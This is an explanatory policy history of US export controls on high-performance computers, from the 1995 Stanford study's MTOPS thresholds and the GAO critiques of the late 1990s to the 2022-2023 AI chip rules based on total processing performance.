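The third approach weighs lost sales against lost security and can justify a threshold above the upper bound. The study illustrates this with a hypothetical chart of the number of applications and the number of installed computers at each speed. If a few applications lie just above the lower bound, in a range where many customers want computers, the government might set the threshold above those applications to allow the sales. It should not raise the threshold past a large group of applications to decontrol a range where few customers buy. Ideally, the threshold sits above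 a peak in the market and below a peak in the applications, though the study warns that such a point may not exist.

Using current installations to estimate future sales is risky because demand can grow quickly once prices fall, as the authors noted. A bigger weakness is that the team counted applications without trying to rank military programmes by importance, so a peak on the chart might consist of ten minor projects, while a single entry elsewhere could be the most important. Comparing the two curves also requires deciding how much export revenue an application is worth, which the study did not attempt.

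### The four options

In June 1995 at least 250 of the world's 500 fastest listed installations were above the lower bound, so there were still computers that export controls could cover. The study found one cluster of applications above that bound starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another starting at about 10,000. It gave the government four possible ranges for a new threshold.

A threshold of **4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS** would restrict every computer that governments can restrict. It would hold only marginally through 1995 and would soon be obsolete. Exporters would also keep arguing that a small cluster of workstations could do the same work as the computers they had to license. The authors thought such a limit might still be useful as the speed above which officials look more closely at a sale.

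Setting the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the 5,000 to 7,000 range, would do little harm to security because very few applications lay between 4,000 and 7,000. The immediate gain in trade would also be small, because manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines at about that level, for millions of dollars each. The main advantage was that the threshold would last longer, since the lower bound was not expected to pass 7,000 until 1997. Prices were also expected to drop below a million dollars within one to three years, which would create a much larger market.

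The authors saw "little compelling reason" for a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. It would release from control the computers needed for developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images and detecting missiles from ships. The rising lower bound would eventually force the government to accept a limit this high, but in 1995 the probable damage to security outweighed the probable gain in sales.

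**10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS.** A limit this high would also give up control over the computers needed for military weather prediction, some unmanned aircraft, and nuclear blast simulation by countries with test data. The authors considered this loss significant and, for now, unnecessary.

Goodman and colleagues advised the government to choose a threshold near either the lower or the upper bound, depending on how cautious it wanted to be. Their reasons nevertheless favor 7,000 MTOPS, which would protect almost everything that 5,000 would and last about a year longer.

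The case against the two higher ranges is weaker than it looks. The 10,000 MTOPS requirement for weather forecasting, for example, was roughly the rating of the computers that American forecasters already owned. If other countries would accept coarser forecasts, a limit of 10,000 MTOPS would protect less than the study assumed. The authors acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware may develop methods that need less computing, but they had no way to compare Russian or Chinese programs with American ones.

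### How the bounds move

The study's main diagram shows each application as a stalactite, hanging from the performance of the fastest computer in existence down to the application's minimum requirement. As methods improve, the tip for a fixed problem moves down. Meanwhile, the lower bound on the performance that export controls can restrict rises. Once it reaches the tip, controls can no longer keep the necessary computer from anyone. This loss is permanent because a computer that has solved a problem once can solve it again.

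A rough calculation shows how long a control can last. If the lower bound doubles every *a* years and better methods halve a requirement every *b* years, the two meet after

*t* = log₂(*m*/*L*) ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*) years.

The study's forecast, from 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of the decade, implies a doubling about every 2.3 years. If methods don't improve, an application that needs 10,000 MTOPS becomes uncontrollable in the first half of 1998. If methods halve the requirement every five years, a rate chosen only for illustration, that happens in mid-1997. The towed sonar system that needed 120,000 MTOPS would remain controllable until about 2006 in the first case and early 2003 in the second. With better methods, a requirement twelve times as large therefore extends control by less than six years.

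Controls can therefore last only if demanding new uses keep appearing. The authors expected this to happen, and recalled early predictions that the world would need fewer than a dozen computers like ENIAC, one of the first electronic machines. A larger version of an old problem, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, also counts as a new use. But military laboratories have limited budgets, and a growing number were buying cheap commercial equipment instead of the fastest machine available. If American programmes run on computers that anyone can buy, there is nothing left to withhold. Controls would also fail if manufacturers stopped building special machines that were much faster than those on the open market.

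The authors recommended a review at least once a year. They also proposed that the government eventually keep a list of the applications it wanted to protect, and remove each one when other countries could run it on uncontrolled computers at a similar cost. Officials would then judge a computer by its memory, internal connections, size and reliability as well as its speed. A fast machine with too little memory for any application on the list could be exported freely.

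This would have dealt with the worst faults of a limit in MTOPS, including its failure to distinguish an airborne computer from an office one. But it would have required much better data than the government had, and licensing officers would have lost the single number that made the existing rule easy to apply.

### The thresholds of January 1996

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, a month before the study's publication, and the CISAC work supplied much of the basis for it. As GAO describes the regulation, it sorted countries into four tiers:

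| Tier | Countries | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | States that the United States accused of supporting terrorism | Exports essentially prohibited |

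The study supports the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS. That limit is at the top of the second option, just below the first cluster of applications, and in January 1996 it was still above the lower bound. But according to the study's forecast, it would be out of date within about a year. The government did not announce a higher limit until July 1999.

The military figure of 2,000 MTOPS is less than half the study's lower bound, so by the same reasoning it is ineffective. A Chinese weapons institute that could not get a licence for a 3,000 MTOPS computer could buy one through a third party, or buy a smaller workstation and upgrade it. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000. It matches the figure the export promotion committee proposed in 1993, long before the Stanford team surveyed any applications.

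A stricter military limit can be useful even if it does not stop the work. A licence application gives officials a chance to examine the buyer, much like the trigger in the study's first option. A refusal also keeps an American company from openly supplying a foreign weapons laboratory, and it may force the laboratory to pay a middleman and do without technical support. Losing that support may not matter much, since the study describes machines below the lower bound as easy to run for years without the manufacturer. The study does not analyse separate limits for civilian and military buyers, and its method produces one number for a given year, whoever the customer is.

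A double limit also requires someone to tell civilian and military buyers apart. The new rule gave that job to the exporter, who often knew less about a Chinese institute than American intelligence did. Approved computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. A GAO official told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, in a hearing published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), that China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, all supposedly for civilian use. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, the military limit, to a tier 3 country, even if the buyer was civilian. Officials had ten days to object.

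At the same hearing, William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, said that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then looked at national security. GAO wanted national security considered first. The administration's order follows the Stanford method, which starts from the lower bound, and it saves officials from studying applications that they cannot protect. But if they never study those applications, they cannot say what the country has given up or prepare for the consequences.

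### The 1998 follow-up

In April 1998 the government released a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998). The study examined whether the three premises behind the controls still held, and what range of thresholds could satisfy them. It concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. There were plenty of military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find any that strongly met all three premises.

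A first atomic bomb is important enough to justify export controls, and several countries might build one, but a personal computer is sufficient for the work. A full three-dimensional simulation of an ageing warhead needs an extremely powerful computer, but few countries have the weapons, the test data and the desire to run such a simulation.

Looking for applications that strongly meet every premise is a stricter test than the one in the 1995 study. That study treated the first premise as satisfied because some demanding applications existed, and left it to policymakers and intelligence agencies to judge which countries could use the results. Part of the apparent decline since 1995 may therefore come from the stricter test. The authors still had little information about how other countries used computers for military work, so their judgement of what an adversary would pursue remained uncertain.

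The follow-up also found that nearly 44 per cent of the American defence applications it examined were running below 7,000 MTOPS, the civilian limit for tier 3, so more than half were running at or above it. The 1995 study had found that about two-thirds of its development projects could manage with clusters or networks of uncontrolled machines. Both findings can be true because a project may use a much faster computer than it needs. The follow-up predicted that more applications would appear above 30,000 MTOPS as new machines arrived, but that most would be larger or more detailed versions of existing work. Such applications still add to the case for export controls, though each is a weaker reason for them than a weapon that nobody could design before.

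In *Joint Study on High Performance Computers Availability and Strategic Importance* (1998), the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) invited the press to the study's release on 23 April. It stressed falling prices, easier upgrades and a thriving trade in new and used machines, some of it by mail order. It added that the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That prediction was easy to get right, because the 1995 study had already judged machines of twice that speed uncontrollable.

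Reinsch's testimony in September 1998 allows a better check of the 1995 forecast, whose growth rate implies a lower bound of about 11,000 MTOPS for that month. He said that manufacturers had sold a few thousand computers of 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS and hundreds of faster ones, and that the government could not realistically keep weapons developers from secretly obtaining machines much below 10,000. Reinsch was defending his own department's policy, but his sales figures fit the forecast reasonably well, since a few thousand machines is near the top of the range at which companies had said they would lose track.

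Upgrades were the easiest part of this problem to address with new rules. GAO reports that the follow-up discussed a proposal to license each computer according to the highest speed it could reach, rather than its speed when it left the factory. Buyers could then no longer get round the limit by ordering a two-processor machine and adding processors later. But many ordinary small machines would count as fast, so exporters would need more licences unless the government raised the threshold at the same time.

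*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* provided much of the basis for the government's 1999 changes. In January 2001, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, Clinton raised the tier 3 limit from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. The new limit was about twelve times the civilian figure of 1996 and more than five times the speed that the lower bound would pass by the end of the decade, according to the first study's forecast. It allowed a civilian buyer in China to get a computer rated at 80,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. The planned radar-imaging aircraft needed that much computing, which no portable computer could supply in 1995.

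## The auditors' objection that the military need was never defined

The government based the 1996 limits on a survey of American military computing and on estimates of which American machines were too widespread to control. It had no comparable survey of what China, Russia, India or Pakistan used computers for. After American machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the basis for the limits. GAO published its findings on 16 September 1998, along with a second report that Congress had required by law. The reports started a two-year argument among auditors, officials and the computer industry about what the controls were supposed to protect.

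### What GAO found in 1998

The Commerce and Defense Departments had asked that the 1995 Stanford study assess how selected countries could use high-performance computers for military purposes. GAO found that it discussed only American uses. The study's principal author told the auditors that the government did not systematically collect data on foreign uses, so there was too little to make an assessment. The study had recommended gathering better data, but officials raised the limits without waiting for it.

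A university team with three months could hardly discover what programs a Chinese missile institute was running, so this explanation excuses the authors, but not the government, which had asked for the assessment and then acted without it.

American officials who inspected an exported computer could confirm that it was in the right place, but not what it was computing. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's real use was easy to conceal. China had not allowed such inspections until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

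No one had carried out a threat analysis either. A former deputy assistant secretary of defense said his department had not done one because nobody had asked it to. Officials instead assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including a country's weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. These criteria can show that China is a riskier customer than Brazil, but not whether China's limit should be 2,000 or 20,000 MTOPS. Officials had no explanation for the 2,000 MTOPS limit on military buyers.

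Better information was available on nuclear weapons. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered material on how countries of concern could use fast computers to design weapons, or to improve advanced ones without testing. The Commerce Department said the government did not use this material in its decision. The Energy Department's formal study came two and a half years after the new limits took effect.

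Other military uses had received even less attention. When GAO asked about missiles and chemical, biological and conventional weapons, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information on how specific countries would use the computers. The Defense Department had begun a study in early 1998 but had not finished it by September, partly because the Commerce Department did not supply the information Defense had requested until after 1 July.

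The National Security Council refused to give GAO the data and analyses behind the final discussions between agencies. These may have included some assessment of foreign uses. But Defense Department officials told GAO that nobody had assessed in 1995 what military advantages particular countries could gain, which makes an undisclosed threat analysis unlikely.

### How the Commerce and Defense Departments replied

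The Commerce Department replied that GAO had focused on the wrong subject. It said the decision rested on rapid technical change, the wide availability of computers, the difficulty of controlling them, and the limited number of security applications that needed fast ones. It also said that many military tasks could run on computers whose export nobody could control, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the Stanford study.

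GAO countered that the Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies described high-performance computing as important for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction. This rebuttal is weak because a technology can be important to American forces even if lacking it is not the main obstacle for another country. The Stanford study supports the Commerce Department on stealth aircraft, but not on work such as modelling sonar in shallow water, which the study describes as beyond the capability of uncontrolled machines. Commerce's argument therefore justifies removing controls for some uses but not all.

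The Commerce Department said that policymakers had not received the laboratories' information before the decision, and that experts within the Energy Department disagreed about how much the computers helped foreign nuclear programmes. GAO replied that the laboratories had supplied the information when the auditors asked for it, and that the Energy Department's official study contained no dissent. The Commerce Department conceded GAO's criticism by saying that policymakers had not received the information. If the experts did disagree, that was a reason to consult them before choosing the limits.

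The Defense Department's reply did not rebut GAO's main criticism. The department said that the Stanford study was only one of many sources, that it had "considered" the security risks in 1995, and that it had identified American applications at various speeds. GAO had reviewed all four sources that the agencies named, and found that officials consistently cited only the Stanford study. The department's briefing slides for Congress in October 1995 drew almost exclusively on that study. The department produced no document showing how it had considered the risks, and its list of American applications did not cover China's or India's.

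The departments had a stronger case on controllability. If a government can't keep a computer from a buyer, a ban will fail even if the government knows how the buyer will use it. GAO accepted that technical change was making control harder, but wanted proof that it had become impossible: actual numbers of machines, the cost of enforcement, and a comparison with other ways of extending the controls. The Stanford study described the costs of preventing leakage as no longer tolerable but did not calculate them. The Commerce Department claimed that tens of thousands or even millions of machines were in use worldwide, but gave GAO no evidence when asked for it.

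The two sides also used different measures of availability. GAO asked whether buyers in tier 3 could get comparable computers from non-American suppliers without restriction, and concluded that they could not above 2,000 MTOPS. American exporters reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals. Energy Department officials believed that India's best machines ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India had not let them test one, and China's confirmed machines were rated at about 2,500. The 2,000 MTOPS limit therefore roughly matched what tier 3 countries could build for themselves, which comes closer to justifying it than anything officials offered.

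The Commerce Department called this measure a Cold War concept, because a buyer could obtain an American computer through a dealer in another country. The department's own measure is more useful for judging whether a ban will work. But the government had little data on such purchases, and GAO received no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which largely agreed with GAO, added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

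### The President's justification in 1999

In 1997 Congress required the President to justify any increase in the limits on computer exports by addressing the foreign supply of the affected computers, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. President Clinton submitted a justification in July 1999, when he raised the tier 3 limits from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 to 6,500 for military ones. In November GAO reported that the justification covered supply and military uses but did not assess the effect on security.

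The administration conceded that computers of every speed served virtually all military applications, and that computers below any limit it might set would still have significant military use. The machines it was releasing from control could help with advanced aircraft design, submarine detection and radar. It would have kept them under control if they had not been so widely available.

In addressing the effect on security, the administration described the importance of a strong American computer industry. The Commerce and Defense Departments defended this by arguing that the armed forces depended on the industry and that its health was the most serious security issue. GAO agreed that economic strength mattered, but said the law called for an assessment of the effects of military use. It added that only 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports had gone to tier 3 countries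 between January 1996 and September 1997. Lost sales may well do more harm than a better-equipped Chinese laboratory, but officials can't show this without estimating what the laboratory would gain.

The administration warned, as the Stanford study had, that the speed of the computer used for a task is a poor guide to what the task demands. That warning also applies to what GAO told the Senate in February 2000. GAO said that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and that Russian and Chinese military buyers could now import such machines without a licence. GAO had criticised the Stanford study for describing only American uses, but now relied on American uses itself to illustrate the danger.

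### Limits set by forecast

GAO could not check the claim of wide availability because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and the administration had not explained how it applied the terms. Officials told the auditors that they had based the figure of 12,300 MTOPS on the expected speed of a computer that did not yet exist, one with eight Intel processors due in mid-2000. Intel's estimate for it was 12,251 MTOPS. The estimate for four processors was 6,250, just below the new military limit.

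Computers with eight Intel Pentium processors had gone on sale only in the summer of 1999. The Defense Department said that four- and eight-processor machines would be produced in the millions, but the industry forecast that it and the Commerce Department had used projected sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that customers would need the seller to make modifications before they could add a Pentium III processor.

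GAO thought these facts suggested that the machines might still be controllable, but they are not strong evidence for that. Companies had expected to lose track of the machines once there were several thousand, and even 200,000 would be far more than that. Most would go to buyers in the United States and allied countries, but some of those buyers could resell them. The Defense Department had exaggerated, but it was probably right that many of these machines would soon be beyond control.

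GAO recommended that the Commerce Department define both terms. The department first replied that the terms required judgement. GAO reported that by May 2000 the department had a definition of controllability that included sales volumes for certain processors that foreign users could easily assemble into computers. Even so, the administration relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales.

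Forecasts of this kind could be badly wrong. IT World Canada describes a later GAO review of a threshold increase based on the expectation that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system. GAO called the decision "analytically weak", partly because it lacked an adequate assessment of the security effects.

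In February 2000 Clinton announced another increase, to 12,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 20,000 for civilian ones. Later that month Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the government had still not stated which security interests it was protecting at each speed, or how countries of concern could benefit from the machines.

Johnson asked, for example, whether the United States wanted to keep an advantage in the computers inside its deployed weapons or to deny other countries the computers needed to develop new weapons. The answer could greatly change the limit, since a weapon such as the F-22 could need faster computers on board than those used to design it. Johnson left open whether a proper analysis would support tighter controls, saying it might show that the real dangers lay above the existing limits or that MTOPS was the wrong measure.

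### The hearing of May 2000

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) records arguments from an opponent of looser controls and an industry representative. The Senate was considering a bill that would generally end licensing for mass-market goods and goods available abroad. Another proposal would cut the time Congress had to review new computer limits from six months to 30 days.

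Gary Milhollin, who had opposed the computer sales to Brazil ten years earlier, warned that the bill could free much more than computers from export controls. One example was a precision switch used in the firing circuits of nuclear weapons, 120 of which Iraq had recently tried to buy as spare parts for kidney treatment machines. He also argued that the United States had always used its fastest computers for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that other countries could reasonably be expected to do the same. This was a guess about foreign needs based on American practice, although Russia's announced plans for its imported computers gave it some support.

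His better argument was that Cold War controls had worked without being airtight, because Soviet buyers who obtained a machine illegally often got no training, manuals or spare parts. This argument did not depend on how much computing a weapon needs. He also proposed a warning list of 50 Chinese companies. An order from any of them would require a licence application, which the government could approve.

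A list of buyers lets officials act without estimating the computing needs of a missile programme. The government was already partly using this approach, because exporters had to give notice of planned sales to tier 3 countries. GAO had examined 939 of these notices and found that agencies objected to 101, mostly because the buyer might be involved in military or weapons work. Only 16 of those 101 sales later received licences. However, a list requires good information about companies, and a weapons institute can order through a firm that isn't on it.

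Dan Hoydysh spoke for the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group whose members wanted to sell business servers with two, four or eight processors. He said foreign competitors could supply these servers with less delay. He did not want to release true supercomputers, such as the machine of roughly 5 million MTOPS that France had ordered to simulate its nuclear weapons. In his written statement, Hoydysh (2000) added that performance-based controls were becoming difficult to administer.

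The comparison with the French machine leaves out most of the military work in between, which makes a server look harmless. Hoydysh expected a four-processor server with Intel's next chip to reach about 27,000 MTOPS, more than the 21,125 MTOPS of the Cray that American engineers had used for submarine design. Such speed in an ordinary business computer is a reason to doubt that controls could work, but a foreign navy might still have a use for one.

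Milhollin and Hoydysh also disagreed about how much licensing cost American companies. Milhollin said tier 3 countries accounted for about 5 per cent of American high-performance computer exports, and thought companies would succeed or fail in the large civilian markets. Hoydysh said tier 3 accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of company sales, and argued that even 5 per cent paid for research that kept American firms ahead. These percentages are shares of different totals, and neither speaker estimated how many sales licensing prevented.

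Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, thought the government's method was circular. If officials decide what is controllable from what American companies plan to manufacture, the companies' plans determine the limit. Johnson told the committee that this was a fair analysis. He also conceded that the Stanford study might have reached the right figure in 1995 by luck, since GAO's complaint was that the study lacked the data to support it.

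The industry won part of what it wanted. In July 2000 the Senate voted 86 to 11 to shorten the review period to 60 days (Computerworld, 2000). The House had passed a similar measure in May.

### Three meanings of "not well defined"

Critics who said that the military need was not well defined could have meant that nobody knew it, that it varied too much for a single number, or that it no longer mattered because the computers could not be controlled. These complaints have different evidence and different remedies.

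The computing needs of foreign work on missiles and on chemical, biological and conventional weapons were largely unknown. GAO's 1998 interviews are good evidence of this, because the agencies that should have had the information said they did not. GAO's objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, since the laboratories had relevant information that officials failed to request. GAO proposed that the Defense Department study how countries of concern used computers, and at what speeds. That was sensible, but inspections could not reveal such uses, so the department would have needed intelligence from other sources.

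Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that a military need can be known and still vary too much for a single limit. Further study would not have reduced the wide range of the Los Alamos figures to one speed, but it could have helped officials judge a particular sale to a particular country. The 1996 rules did distinguish between groups of countries, but they placed 50 countries in tier 3, so Estonia had the same limits as China.

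The government's main defence was that computers could no longer be controlled. Its best evidence was that, by February 2000, American companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, along with most of the other components for building four- and eight-processor computers. Four years later, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many were faster than the military limit announced in 1999. The government was right about the trend but had poor evidence for the timing of each increase in the limits.

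When computers are too widely available to control, the remedy is to raise the limit or abandon it. The threat analysis GAO wanted would not have made the 1996 limits enforceable. But the Commerce Department was wrong to answer GAO's question about military use by pointing to availability, because the armed forces still need to know which new capabilities to expect. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported in 2006 that critics were still complaining, as GAO had, that the government had not sufficiently explained how the most recent increases would affect national security.

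## Chip export rules since 2022 and their stated military uses

The United States spent most of the 1990s raising its limits on computer exports as ordinary computers reached them. In October 2022 it imposed new limits on exports of AI chips to China and of parts for Chinese supercomputers. The Commerce Department justified these limits with a longer list of military uses than the White House had given in the early 1990s, but it did not estimate how much computing any of those uses needs.

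### The uses named in 2022

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using supercomputers and advanced chips to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and for hypersonic and other advanced missiles. It was also using them to make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. The bureau also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens, a non-military use.

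The US Bureau of Industry and Security was most specific in its claim about nuclear weapons. In 2015 it had restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American parts to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. The bureau believed that both were used in work on nuclear explosives, but it did not describe the calculations in its notice. In 2022 it tightened the restrictions on the university and 27 other Chinese organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres.

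The new limits applied to all buyers in China. The 1996 rules had set a higher limit for civilian buyers than for military ones, and left exporters to tell them apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, had made this too difficult. It would review most applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the exporter made a strong enough case for approval. The bureau expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year for chips and computers, and five for supercomputer projects.

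A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau accounted for length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and AI programs mostly use numbers of 8 or 16 bits, since they can tolerate rounding. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips training a large AI model need fast links because they have to keep sharing results, as processors running a weather model do.

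The bureau defined a supercomputer separately, as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. The size condition excludes distant computers linked over the internet. Sellers needed a licence for a wide range of parts if they knew the parts would go into such a machine in China. One commenter complained that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a smaller computer past the speed threshold. American officials had faced the same problem with expandable workstations in the 1990s.

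### Nuclear simulation and the 100-petaflops limit

Of all the limits, the one on supercomputers is most closely connected with a particular weapon, but it is far above the speeds at which American laboratories first simulated whole nuclear weapons in three dimensions. ASCI White, which ran the first such simulation, had less than one eight-thousandth of the speed in the 2022 definition. Cielo, which made these simulations routine, had about one seventieth.

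When the bureau restricted the university in 2015, the Chinese machines it linked to nuclear work were also below the limit. TianHe-1A had a peak speed of 4.7 petaflops and TianHe-2 about 55, according to the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers at the time. An upgrade later took TianHe-2 to just over 100 petaflops. The limit may therefore reflect the speed of China's best-known machines in 2022, or it may just be a round number.

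Even a limit as high as 100 petaflops can affect nuclear work. The United States maintains its own weapons with a computer more than 27 times as fast, and China has far less test data to make up for slower machines. The limit might leave Chinese designers less certain about a new or ageing warhead, but it would not prevent them from running three-dimensional simulations.

The chip limit, which was evidently designed with AI in mind, suits nuclear simulation even less. Such simulation generally needs 64-bit numbers, for which the limit of 4,800 works out to 75 trillion operations a second. A chip could therefore perform 74 trillion 64-bit operations a second, six times the peak speed of ASCI White, and stay below the limit, provided that it gained little speed on shorter numbers.

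### Total processing performance

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips. Its A800, made for China, did arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the rule's condition on link speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its products for China around that condition. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

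The bureau kept the arithmetic score but gave it a clearer definition and a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

If a chip works with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Like MTOPS, TPP is a theoretical peak and doesn't account for memory, but it rates a single chip rather than a whole computer.

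This creates an obvious loophole, since three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each have more combined arithmetic power than one chip at the limit. To close it, the bureau added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. If each of the three chips measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.8, which is enough to bring it under the strictest controls. For chips meant for data centres and bound for China, the 2023 limits worked as follows:

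| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which had 25 days to object |

Military buyers could not use the notice procedure. Chips for personal computers faced lighter rules, although a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more also required notice.

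Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have triggered a notice at that TPP. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence when the 2023 rule took effect.

### Where the numbers came from

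The limits of 2022 and 2023 closely match the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 to 2022. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of 6.04, slightly above the 5.92 limit. These three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Commerce had similarly matched its controls to the Cray-1 in 1988.

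Military needs figured less directly in the reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that it wanted to control chips useful for training advanced AI "with military applications", and gave a new list of those applications, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons. The argument has two steps, in which a powerful chip helps someone train a large model and the model then helps an army. The TPP limit concerns only the first step. To derive the limit from a military need, the bureau would have had to estimate how large a model each use requires and how many chips it takes to train one.

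Officials also had the broader aim of keeping a large lead in key technologies. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) traces the rules to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave three weeks earlier. Sullivan said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead and should keep "as large of a lead as possible". When a commenter brought up the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy and responded to the speed of advances that could serve the most sensitive national security activities.

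The government set the limit close to the best commercial chips because it wanted a general lead over China, and it based the exact figure on the A100. Officials thought the lead mattered because of the chips' military uses. A government that wants the largest possible lead does not need to know how much computing a missile designer requires, because any increase in China's computing power reduces that lead. It also lacks the usual reason for raising a limit. In the 1990s officials raised limits once computers had spread too widely to control, whereas Sullivan's policy would leave a limit in place as American chips improved, so that the gap widened.

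AI chips are also easier to control than the workstations of the 1990s. Only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and each chip needs specialised memory that is in short supply. The controllability premise, one of three that Goodman and colleagues set out in 1995, is therefore stronger for these chips than it was for most computers of that time. The premise that important military problems require AI chips is harder to establish.

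### Whether China's forces need the chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces did not need his company's chips. He said the country already had plenty of computing capacity, including supercomputers built by its own engineers, and that its military could not rely on American technology because Washington might cut off the supply. Huang had a large commercial interest in selling to China, but others had made a similar argument. A commenter on the 2022 rule cited research finding that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. The commenter also expected that China could eventually produce better ones, more slowly and at a high cost.

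The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some Chinese weapons might not depend on the most advanced chips, but maintained that such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design other advanced weapons. It gave no figures for either.

The 1995 survey of American military computing supports Huang's position on older kinds of work. The largest requirement it recorded was 120,000 MTOPS, or about 0.12 trillion operations a second, for a towed sonar system. That is roughly 1/600 of what an uncontrolled chip could do on 64-bit numbers under the 2022 limit. Judged by peak speed, one chip that China could buy freely could now run any project in that survey. Designers of newer weapons use more detailed simulations, but a less ambitious adversary may manage without them.

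Some military AI needs little computing too. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognises what is in a photograph, in less than a week on two Nvidia gaming chips. Each chip had a TPP of about 51 by the later formula. Recognising camouflaged vehicles in radar images is harder, and a modern system for doing so would be larger. But its designers could use nearly fifty times the computing power of AlexNet's two chips before they needed a chip at the 4,800 limit.

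The case for controls is stronger for large language models, which can help with planning, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks. Reuters reported in June 2025 that, according to an American official, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of China's military and defence industry. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the V3 model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. The figure leaves out earlier experiments.

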